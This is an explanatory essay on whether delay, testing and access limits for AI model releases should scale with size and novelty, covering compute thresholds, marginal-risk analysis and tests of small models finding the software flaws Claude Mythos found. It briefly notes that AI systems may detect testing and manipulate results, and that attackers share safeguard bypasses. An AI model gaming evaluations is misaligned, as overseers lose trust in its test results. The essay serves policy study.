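# Should caution about releasing AI models scale with their size and novelty?

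## What does it mean to scale caution with size and novelty?

Every company that builds AI models has to decide when to let outsiders use a new one, and on what terms. Some people think delay and scrutiny should increase with a model's size, capability or novelty, so that small and older models are released readily while the largest and newest wait. Their opponents include people who want the same duties for every model and people who would grade models by something other than size and newness. The debate dates back to at least 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages. It became urgent in 2026, when companies and the US government kept several of the strongest models from the public for weeks or months.

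### Models, weights and compute

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer. Nearly all leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are called the model's weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

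The finished weights are a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Producing the file may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying it costs almost nothing, and much of the argument about release depends on that difference.

People measure a model's size by its number of parameters (the numbers, mostly weights, learned during training) or by its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP). Compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the parameter count, and lawmakers in the EU and California define their thresholds in terms of compute. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models now available, whatever its size.

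### From internal use to open weights

A new model is first used only inside the company that built it, and release begins when outsiders get access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options in six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable weights, and fully open. Companies also choose whether to open a release to everyone or gate it, which means admitting only users they have selected.

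The most cautious way to release a model beyond internal use is a limited preview. *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* (Moon, 2026) reported that OpenAI introduced the model in June 2026 to a "small group of trusted partners". A limited preview is defender-first access if the company picks its first users because they protect systems that attackers might target.

The next option is hosted access. The model runs on the developer's servers, and users reach it through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, or train it further on their own examples. With open weights, the developer publishes the model file for anyone to download. A fully open release also includes the training data and the code.

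Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, treats publishing the weights as the critical boundary. Before that point, a developer can update safety filters, watch for abuse, cut off a user or shut the service down. Meta did something similar when it withdrew the public demo of its language model Galactica within three days. OpenAI said in a comment to the NTIA, a US government agency, that hosting its models let it reduce risks it discovered only after launch, often in ways that would have been impossible if it had published the weights.

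Open weights come with "no undo button", as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary*. Download sites can take a model down, which hinders casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can still run it, remove its safeguards and share it. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot make people install it.

The earlier steps are less reversible than they look, though. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but according to Solaiman the weights leaked after 12 days. Rivals can also train their own models on a hosted model's answers, a technique called distillation. Closing the hosted service afterwards doesn't affect those models or undo any harm that users have already caused.

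### Delay, scrutiny and limits on access

"Caution" can mean three separate policies: delay, scrutiny, and limits on access. Scrutiny means that a model has to pass testing and review before release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in June 2026 that frontier models, like airplanes, should have to go through technical testing. Limits on access restrict who may use a model, or which of its functions they get.

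In practice, delay, testing and access limits overlap, since testing takes time and a limited preview lets testers observe how people use the model. But a company can finish testing during internal use and release the model the same day, or hold a model back for six months and learn nothing. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight release, treats GPT-2's rollout as the standard example of using time as a policy instrument. It contrasts this with structured access, in which users can reach the model only through the developer. Access limits need not depend on the model's size. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes tiers based on the user's purpose, from learning to frontier work, with regulators running them instead of developers.

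Delaying a model's release also doesn't limit its internal use unless that is restricted separately. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 note from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, objects to delaying release while internal use continues unrestricted, because this widens the gap between the models insiders have and those everyone else has.

The phrase "staged release" makes these policies even harder to tell apart, because people use it in two senses. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, describes how its meaning changed in the post *Staged release*. For GPT-2, it meant publishing the weights of a weaker version before those of the full system and using the interval to notice problems. For models available only through an API, it has no precise definition but means starting narrowly, perhaps with a weaker version, few users, or fine-tuning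 switched off. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safety measures, lists staged release of weights and gradual release of access separately. Its staged release of weights also differs from GPT-2's, because the developer first offers hosted access, then publishes the weights if it is confident that the risk is minimal.

A company can stage a release by version, releasing a small model publicly to learn about a large one, or by audience, giving a few people access to the large model itself. Stein-Perlman doubted that staging adds much for ordinary launches, since few of them advance the frontier far, but expected it to matter more once modest advances could enable catastrophic misuse. This is already a graduated view, in which the care a release needs depends on how dangerous the next step is.

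### Size, capability, novelty and age

A graduated rule needs something to grade by, and "larger and newer" covers at least four candidates.

Size is the easiest criterion to apply because a company knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before the run is over, and an outsider can check the figure against a threshold. But size is only a proxy for capability and risk. Özcan and colleagues noted that some of the ten most downloaded open text generators were about 400 times as large as others. They took this as a sign of very different capabilities and risks, but conceded that size is no longer a perfect measure of either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that recent gains have come increasingly from refinement after the initial training and from extra computation when a model is used.

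Measured capability is a more direct sign of danger. Testers check, for instance, whether a model can help with a cyberattack or with work on a biological weapon. Many large developers have published policies that tie extra safeguards to the results. If a model crosses a stated threshold, the company restricts access or withholds the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos over cybersecurity concerns. However, Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

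Novelty is how far a model's abilities or design go beyond anything already in wide use, so it depends on what else is available, not on the model alone. If a would-be attacker can already get another model or tool with about the same capability, releasing one more adds little risk. The risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools is usually called marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out a flaw in judging each release this way, which is that a series of small increases, each acceptable compared with the last, can add up to a large one.

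Age is the time since a model or capability first appeared, and the lag is the time between that first appearance and wider availability. A model's weights stay the same as it ages, so any change in risk comes from defenders repairing their systems, researchers studying similar models and rivals publishing equivalents. Age is therefore a stand-in for falling novelty and better preparation, but a poor one if nobody used the time to prepare.

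The same model can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. A model distilled from a frontier one may be small but new and highly capable. A model that a company has used internally for two years is old but may still be novel to everyone outside the company.

### The argument in five premises

EleutherAI's *why release a large language model* gives an early version of the argument that caution should scale with size and novelty. The volunteer collective was defending its plan to publish a free counterpart of OpenAI's GPT-3. Because GPT-3 already existed and no catastrophe had followed, the group was confident that models of that scale were not "world-endingly dangerous", and it argued that safety researchers needed such models to study. But it would not release a model with one quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what such a model might be capable of.

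Industry practice followed a similar pattern. Solaiman found that developers had generally been more open with language models under six billion parameters and tended to keep more powerful ones closed, especially at large companies. This may reflect caution, but it may also reflect commercial interest.

Put formally, the case for a graduated rule rests on five premises:

1. The expected harm from releasing a model rises with its size or novelty.
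2. That harm rises faster than the benefit of releasing the model.
3. Time before release reduces the harm.
4. Smaller or older models can teach people much of what they need to know about larger and newer ones.
5. Rivals do not erase the delay by releasing something equivalent in the meantime.

Any of the five could be false while the others hold, so each is tested separately below. EleutherAI relied on the fourth and rejected the fifth. It cited an OpenAI estimate that the lead over replications was about six months at best, and concluded that trying to keep the technology from bad actors was futile.

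### Three models under three policies

To see what each premise contributes, suppose a company has three unreleased models. The first is small and does little that free tools can't do. The second is a generation old and about as good as last year's best. The third is the newest and is better than any model outside the company.

Take as the unit the good that the small model would do in one month of public use, and let the monthly benefits of the three models be 1, 4 and 10. Let the expected harm from releasing them today be 5, 50 and 300, counting only harm beyond what existing tools allow. Finally, suppose that each month of preparation removes a tenth of the harm that remains. If *H* is the harm from immediate release and *b* the monthly benefit, a delay of *t* months costs

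*H* × 0.9^*t* + *b* × *t*

in remaining harm plus lost benefit. Waiting another month pays as long as a tenth of the remaining harm exceeds one month's benefit. For the small model a month's wait would save 0.5 and cost 1, so the company should release it at once. The same sum gives three months for the older model and eleven for the newest. The table compares these graduated delays with no delay and with six months for every model; lower totals are better.

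| Model | No delay | Uniform delay (6 months) | Graduated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 8.7 | 5 (no wait) |
| One generation old | 50 | 50.6 | 48.5 (3 months) |
| Newest | 300 | 219.4 | 204.1 (11 months) |
| All three | 355 | 278.7 | 257.6 |

Nearly all the harm from having no delay comes from the newest model. A uniform delay makes the small model's users wait for very little protection and releases the newest model too early, yet it still achieves more than three quarters of the graduated delay's improvement over no delay. The case for a graduated delay is therefore much stronger against no delay than against a sensible uniform one.

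The result depends heavily on the premises. If harm were 12.5 times the monthly benefit for every model, the formula would give all three the same three-month wait, and the graduated rule would become uniform. For larger models to warrant longer waits, harm must grow faster than benefit. The figure of 300 also depends on the kind of release, since a company can end hosted access early but cannot recall open weights.

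If waiting did not reduce harm, the right delay would be zero for every model. This could be the case if releasing the newest model were the only way to learn about it, so it matters whether smaller and older models are similar enough to study in its place. If a rival published an equally capable model in the fourth month, the remaining seven months of the wait would protect almost nobody.

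## Is a larger model a more dangerous one?

Scaling caution with size or novelty makes sense only if harm rises with one of them, and size is much easier to measure. The argument for using size is indirect. More training compute improves a model's general capabilities, and a more capable model can do more harm. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) break this argument into three correlations: compute correlates with loss (how badly a model predicts text it has not seen), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Because these correlations are imperfect, Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, but they still defend using it.

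### What more compute buys

The link between compute and loss is the best established. In 2020 OpenAI published plots in which loss fell steadily as compute, data and parameters increased, a set of relationships known as scaling laws. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that both axes were logarithmic, which hides how much compute the improvement takes. Each further cut in loss by the same percentage requires multiplying the compute by the same factor again.

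Capability follows a similar pattern. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines models' scores on many standard tests into a single scale, found that estimated capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 operations would therefore add only as much capability as going from 10^24 to 10^25, while taking ten times as much additional compute. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found the same upward trend but had to leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because compute estimates for them were lacking.

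Developers can estimate compute with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments into which a model divides text. Each one costs about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust the weights. Suppose a company plans a model with 100 billion parameters and has 10 trillion tokens of text:

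6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

The planned training run would use 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 FLOP at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Doubling the training text would raise the compute to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold, without adding any parameters. A model with a tenth of the parameters and ten times the text would use the same compute as the original plan. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, the estimate normally counts only the active parameters.

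A company can calculate a model's training compute before it buys any computing time, and a cloud provider can check the result without looking at the model. Heim and Koessler add that training costs rise with compute. At their 2024 prices, a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so startups and universities would fall below a high threshold. Capability tests lack these advantages, and they can't be run until the model exists.

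The step from capability to risk is the weakest. More capable models can help with more dangerous projects, and according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, they are also likely to have dangerous abilities not yet seen in existing models. But they make fewer mistakes and can be harder to manipulate, which lowers other risks. Heim and Koessler say there is no data showing which effect is larger. The harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can cope with the misuse.

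### How small models gain the abilities of large ones

*The Closing Window* (2026) points out that thresholds on training compute work only if the models below them stay harmless. This gets harder to ensure as developers learn to train more capable models with the same compute.

Much of the gain comes from better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance is falling, and all three are roughly a factor of three or four per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate of about six, but its results for three model families ranged from no reduction to a factor of 50. At a factor of three per year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about two years, or in about 15 months at a factor of six.

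A developer who trains only small models may not get all of this benefit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the measured gains may come more from larger training runs than from a stream of new ideas. Even so, small models have improved quickly. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, used scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach 35 percent on a set of standard tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. The best model in the data scored 52 percent. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned some models to do well on these tests, so the real gain may be smaller.

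Distillation, in which one model trains on another's answers, is a quicker way to make a small model capable. A small "student" model can learn from the clean, worked examples of a large "teacher" instead of from raw text, so it needs far less compute. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, describes how a company could use a teacher above the EU's compute threshold to produce a student below it that is nearly as capable. Fine-tuning an existing model also takes little compute, typically less than 1 percent of what the original training used, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

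However, distillation spreads abilities that a large training run has already produced in the teacher model. It makes size a poor guide to how dangerous the student model is, but it does little to weaken the case for watching the largest models, where new abilities are still likely to appear first.

A model can also make up for modest training by using more computation on each answer, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by generating many answers and picking the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability needing 10^26 training operations when a model answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 if the model uses enough computation when answering. This extra computation doesn't count towards a training threshold. But the user has to pay for it on every question, so this approach suits a few determined people better than a large number of casual users.

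Some hazards need little general ability. AI tools for biology do narrow jobs, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that these tools need about 100 times less training compute than general models, and note that the quality of their data matters more. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, therefore set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. This threshold was easy to check but was a poor measure of biological danger. One model soon exceeded it sixfold, but Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, saw no clear sign that this model or others close to the line were riskier than earlier ones. A developer could also have avoided the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total.

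Fraud is possible with even smaller models. Puri cites a study in which people recognized fake speech only about 60 percent of the time, although it came from lightweight models, one with fewer than 10 million parameters. Puri also estimated that ten older data-center chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would provide enough computing power for a campaign of disinformation, voice cloning or fake images. These estimates cover only the computing, and Puri concedes that models this small may not yet be good enough for every campaign.

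Lowering the threshold enough to stop the harmful campaigns in Puri's study would also stop ordinary work such as training a recommendation engine or predicting protein structures, because that work took more compute than any of the campaigns.

### Hooker's critique and Heim and Koessler's reply

The main exchange over compute thresholds dates from 2024, when governments had just begun to write them into policy. Hooker, a computer scientist, called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One of her reasons was that small models were overtaking large ones. Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon, with 180 billion, and Aya 23 beat BLOOM with only 4.5 percent as many parameters. On one public leaderboard, the best score for a model with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years.

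Hooker also doubted that anyone could say where a threshold belongs. Scaling laws predict loss well, but a regulator needs to know when a particular dangerous ability will appear. Skill at writing code has improved fairly smoothly with scale, while other skills have improved erratically. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 operations over some other number. A count of operations also gives the same result for a model with safety training as for one without. Hooker instead proposed a moving threshold that would pick out the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year, ranked by an index of several measures.

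In both pairs above, the small model was newer, so part of its advantage came from progress made in the meantime. The pairs also compare parameters, not training compute. They are good evidence that a fixed threshold will go out of date, but weaker evidence that size is uninformative about models released at the same time. Even among such models, the larger one is not always markedly better. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

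Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged what thresholds are for. They wanted compute to serve only as a first filter. A company whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needed. If the model proved harmless, the company could drop any precautions already in place. They compared this with the EU's rules for online platforms, under which a site with 45 million monthly users must assess its risks. The number of users doesn't prove that a site is harmful, but it is an easy way to decide which sites to examine. Capability tests and risk estimates would be more accurate than compute, but they are harder to carry out and come later.

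On this reading the two sides are fairly close, since Hooker would also keep compute as one measure among several. They differ most over the models that a filter misses. If the filter catches a harmless model, testing clears it and the company loses some time and money, but a dangerous model that the filter misses may never be tested. Most of Hooker's evidence concerns these missed models. Heim and Koessler answered that other laws would cover some of the small but dangerous models, and that the link between compute and risk would probably weaken slowly enough for regulators to adjust.

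Since then it has become easier for a capable model to fall below a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler expected improvements made after the main training run to help, but not enough for a model to match one trained on orders of magnitude more compute. Ansari's comparison of 10^26 and 10^24 describes such a jump, though it illustrates what longer reasoning might do and does not measure a real pair of models. None of the three threshold regimes in Ansari's survey counts the compute a model uses to answer.

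Fixed thresholds also cover more models every year as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. A threshold that covers that many models gives a regulator much less help in deciding which ones to examine.

Hooker repeated the critique in a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. In September 2026, Ansari summarized the debate by saying that thresholds remain useful for pre-screening but cannot regulate AI on their own. Heim and Koessler had said much the same, so their narrow claim has held up better than the thresholds.

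### Cheap models and the flaws that Mythos found

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and the company limited access to the model. This gave a practical test of whether a dangerous skill requires a very strong model. If small models that anyone can download could do the same work, restricting Mythos would protect very little.

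Stanislav Fort published a test of this within days, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. The article concludes that the system built around a model is what matters, not the model itself. That conclusion suits AISLE, the company Fort founded, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. Fort took two flaws that Anthropic had described and gave eight cheap models the section of code containing each one, with some background. The models got a single question and no tools.

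All eight models detected the first flaw, a 17-year-old bug in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest model had only 3.6 billion active parameters. The second flaw, in a related system called OpenBSD, was much subtler. Only GPT-OSS-120b worked it out in full, and only Kimi K2 worked it out in part. Qwen3 32B rated the first flaw as critical but classified the code containing the second as sound.

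Larger models didn't always do better. DeepSeek R1 failed to work out the second flaw, though it has about seven times as many active parameters as GPT-OSS-120b, which has 5.1 billion. In a separate test, Fort gave models a piece of code that looks unsafe but isn't. GPT-OSS-20b judged it correctly, while the larger GPT-OSS-120b and many expensive models wrongly flagged it as unsafe. Some of those results are from 2025, and Anthropic's newer models have since passed.

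After the article appeared, a reader tried one of the models on the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They flagged the faulty code in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired code in 12 of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in every run. This considerably weakens the original result, since a model that flags almost any code will also flag code with a real flaw.

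Critics also objected that Fort, not the models, had done the hardest part of the search. In the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one commenter said that finding a needle in a haystack is very different from telling a needle apart from a single straw. Others pointed out that recognizing a flaw is much easier than building a working attack. Fort concedes most of this in the article. The question about OpenBSD included a hint about what kind of error to consider, so the scores are an upper limit on what the models could do unaided, and no model had to produce a working attack.

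Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) followed on April 17 with a harder version. Semgrep sells code-scanning tools, so it also has a commercial interest in the answer. It gave five models the whole file containing each flaw, asked them to find the vulnerability, and ran each test eight times per model. The models were flagships from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, plus DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. None of the 80 runs produced a fully correct answer. On the OpenBSD file, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 missed the flaw every time, while Qwen mentioned the right section of code in all eight runs but put it first only once. When Semgrep supplied just the relevant section, most of the models did far better, and all three flagships recognized what was wrong in the FreeBSD code.

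Semgrep's results support the objection that Fort's models had too much help. They don't show that the small models failed because of their size, since the large public models failed too. They also don't show how far ahead Mythos was, because Semgrep did not run it.

A good search system can supply some of the missing help. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that gives a model every file in turn, has it write a briefing on each, and then makes it review its own findings several times. Given whole files and no hints about where to look, six models found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly flagged the repaired version only once. The scanner's instructions covered common types of flaw, which may help explain why it did so much better than Semgrep's short request. The article does not report a test on the harder OpenBSD flaw.

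Fort also ran the scanner on the whole core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files. It returned hundreds of findings, and Fort picked the 30 to 40 most promising for closer review. Some of these were real and previously unknown. The computing for all the experiments in the article cost less than $100.

Sorting through such findings is still a lot of work. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar, who sells training in this kind of work, repeated part of the experiment on about 50 files with two small open models. clearbluejar at first thought both models had missed the FreeBSD flaw, but they usually found it when run again. One model reported 30 findings in its first full run, and 29 of them were false. An extra automated check, using the same model, cut the list to five.

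Later reports also support the view that a good system can make up for a weaker model. In August 2026, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region published an engineer's account of reproducing frontier findings with older commercial models and an open-weight one inside a specialized workflow (APNIC, 2026). AISLE says its system found six flaws in the widely used program curl after Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems had reported none. But AISLE's result compares whole systems, so it doesn't show that a small model could have found the flaws.

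Nearly all of this evidence is about finding flaws. That is most of what defenders need, because they can repair a flaw without building an attack. An attacker has to turn the flaw into a working attack, and Fort accepts that Mythos may be ahead there. The tests show that small models can find flaws, but they don't settle whether small models can also build working attacks, which is the most dangerous part of the skill.

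### General ability and specific hazards

A model's size predicts its average ability better than its ability at any one task. Epoch AI compared scores on individual tests with its index of general capability, which is closely related to training compute. The median correlation was 0.90, but the lowest was 0.46, which means the index accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in scores on that test. These correlations overstate how well the index predicts scores, because Epoch AI builds it from the same tests.

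Fort's scanner trials fit this pattern. GPT-5.4, the most expensive of the six models, was the only one to get every run right on all four tasks, so paying for a stronger model did help overall. But on the FreeBSD flaw, a model with 32 billion parameters did worse than one with 3.6 billion active parameters, so a company comparing the two by size would have been wrong about which posed more risk on that task.

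An early estimate of compute helps a company decide when to start testing a model and how carefully to guard its weights. By the time the company is deciding about release, it can test the finished model directly for the hazards it is worried about, and the results are a better guide than size. A small model that proves good at attacking software may need more caution than a large one that proves poor at it. Size still matters where the tests are likely to miss something, which is most likely when a model can do things that no earlier model could.

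## Does being new make a model riskier?

A new model may be risky because nobody has much experience of how it behaves, or because it lets people do things that no existing tool lets them do. A model can raise either worry without the other. For example, a small model with an unusual design may behave in unexpected ways while being no more capable than freely available software. A model that thousands of trusted users have worked with for a year is fairly well understood, but releasing it could still give attackers something new if it is better than anything the public can get. Experience with a model reduces the uncertainty about it, but the danger from new abilities falls only when substitutes appear or defenders prepare.

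### How well developers can forecast abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argued that developers can predict a large model's loss but not its specific abilities. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was right 8 percent of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80 percent. Google DeepMind's Gopher did little better than guessing on a broad knowledge test at sizes below 6 billion parameters, then scored 60 percent at 280 billion. The paper compared the difference between predicting loss and predicting abilities to weather forecasting, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day.

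Some of this abruptness may come from tests that give credit only for fully correct answers. Suppose a sum has a three-digit answer and a model's chance of getting each digit right is independent of the others. If it gets 20 percent of digits right, it gets under 1 percent of answers right. At 43 percent of digits it gets 8 percent of answers, and at 93 percent it gets 80 percent. Steady progress on the digits would look like a sudden jump in the score. This does little to reduce the safety concern, because someone following instructions for an attack also needs every step to be right.

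A developer can also miss an ability because nobody thought to test for it. Ganguli and colleagues showed this by having language models predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a task for which they thought no one should use a language model. They used data on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for COMPAS, a risk score built for the purpose. When the prompt mentioned race, the model's rate of false alarms was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, a worse ratio than COMPAS's. Both accuracy and bias grew with model size.

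Forecasts of ordinary test scores look better now. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from about 7,000 models on six benchmarks to estimate, for each amount of training compute, a score that only the top 2 percent of models should beat. They then checked these estimates against models released in the following three months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the estimated score was within two percentage points of the forecast. In mathematics, new models kept beating the estimated score.

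These results are of limited use for predicting what a truly new model will do. Zhang and colleagues tested their forecasts only at amounts of compute that earlier models had already used, not on a model larger than any before it. They also warn that a new training method could raise the scores attainable with the same compute. Knowing the compute improved the forecasts only moderately, reducing the average error from 3.6 percentage points to 2.2. And the benchmarks cover skills such as mathematics and following instructions, not attacks on software or work on weapons. Forecasting therefore works best for models that resemble earlier ones, although more novel models need it more.

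### How much a clean record proves

If developers can't predict how a model will behave, they can watch what happens when people use it. Statisticians have a shortcut, called the rule of three, for judging how much a record without incidents proves. Suppose each use of a model has the same small chance *p* of causing a serious incident, and that uses are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no incident in *n* uses is

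(1 − *p*)^*n*

Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate consistent with the clean record at 95 percent confidence. For large *n*, this rate is very close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

A thousand clean tests therefore put the rate below 3 in 1,000. People may use a popular model a billion times, and at that scale the limit is 3 million incidents. A million clean uses lower the limit to 3,000. These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. The last column of the table shows the limits if people notice only one incident in ten.

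| Uses with no known incident | Incidents still possible in a billion uses | If people notice one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 million | 30 million |
| 1 million | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 | 30 |

Missed incidents are a serious problem for this method. A user who gets help with a crime has no reason to report it, and the harm may come months after the conversation.

Attackers also learn, so the risk can change from one use to the next, contrary to what the rule assumes. Once someone finds a way around a model's safeguards and posts it online, thousands of others can copy it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company expects to keep its protections against biological and chemical misuse strong enough but will not guarantee it, citing "continually adaptive attackers". It also warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect when someone is testing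 them and manipulate the result.

Uses of a model are also not independent. A thousand tests that are variations on ten questions may provide little more evidence than ten tests, and a million conversations about homework and recipes reveal almost nothing about what a skilled attacker could do.

All of these problems make a clean record look more reassuring than it is. But the rule overstates the risk when a new model is only a light revision of an old one. If people have used the old model a billion times without trouble, that should count as some evidence that the new one is safe. Legal relief for models similar to earlier ones rests on the same reasoning. However, there is no formula for how much weight to give the old model's record, and even a light revision can remove a safeguard.

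Uncertainty is a good reason to be more careful with a model that differs greatly from its predecessors or that few people have used. A model's age is a poor measure of that uncertainty, since an unused model gets older without anyone learning more about it.

### What a new model adds to existing tools

The other worry is that a new model lets people do harm that they could not have done before. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to assess this marginal risk for models with open weights. For each kind of misuse, an analyst should work through six steps:

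1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new or improved defenses could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two cases. One was automated searches for software flaws, where they judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools to find and repair flaws first, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models.

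They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but the new models made it much easier. Users could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person and pass it on to others with no editing skills. Many of these models were small enough to run on a phone. Defenses were also weak, since people could keep misusing the models already released, whatever safeguards later ones had.

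The finding on software flaws has not held up well. It depended on defenders keeping their better access to the best tools, and on the balance between attack and defense not changing dramatically as models improved. Two years later, Mythos showed how quickly models could improve at finding flaws. This does not discredit the method, because Kapoor and colleagues had listed these assumptions and expected the risk to change. But a finding of low marginal risk applies only to the models and defenses that existed at the time.

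Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had analyzed the risk incompletely, which left open whether it had increased. Kapoor and colleagues add that the framework does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks and cannot account for "unknown unknowns". An analyst can compare a model with existing tools only for hazards that someone has already thought of, so a low marginal risk does not remove the worry about unpredictable abilities.

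The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes scaling the scrutiny of an open model to how it compares with the best closed ones. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that equals them would get standard tests, and one well below them would get a simplified evaluation. The framework acknowledges that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools, and that a comparison made at release does not establish how much harm may follow, partly because users can change a model after its weights are published.

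### Why Anthropic held back the first Claude

Anthropic followed a rule of this kind early on, delaying a release because of the model's novelty rather than its age. The company said in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. By the time of that publication, Claude's lead over the best public models had shrunk, and Anthropic had begun to deploy it.

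The delay seems to have had more to do with competition than with misuse. Anthropic mentions it while explaining that it generally does not publish its capabilities work because it does not want to speed up progress in that area. Releasing a model far ahead of its rivals' models might push them to move faster, whereas releasing one that roughly matches theirs should have less effect. Anthropic believed it needed advanced models for safety research but did not want that research to speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and keeping Claude inside the company served both aims for a while.

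The essay does not report how large the gap had been, how small it had become, or whether the wait prevented any harm. It describes a decision about one model, not a standing rule. By 2024 Anthropic was releasing models it presented as ahead of competing ones.

Not every company could follow this approach at once. Anthropic could wait for the gap to close because other companies kept releasing better models. If all the leading companies waited for someone else to go first, the gap would never close. If one of them did go first, its release would give the others a reason to follow.

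### How small steps add up

If a company may release any model only slightly more dangerous than those already available, each release makes the next one easier to justify. Suppose the limit is a 10 percent increase over the existing risk, and each new model adds 9 percent. No release exceeds the limit, but after 25 of them the risk is 1.09^25, or about 8.6 times what it was at the start.

The essay *marginal risk is bs* objects that a company can make an increase in risk look acceptable by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. More companies make the problem worse, since ten companies that each add 1 percent in a month raise the risk by about 10 percent.

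A commenter on the essay gave a deliberately extreme example with invented figures. Suppose each developer has an 80 percent chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first such system has only a 10 percent chance of being aligned well enough not to. With one developer, the chance of disaster is 72 percent. A second raises it to 86.4 percent, and a third to 89.3 percent. The third developer adds less than three percentage points and could call its contribution small, although the total is close to 90 percent. Marginal risk can therefore shrink as total risk grows.

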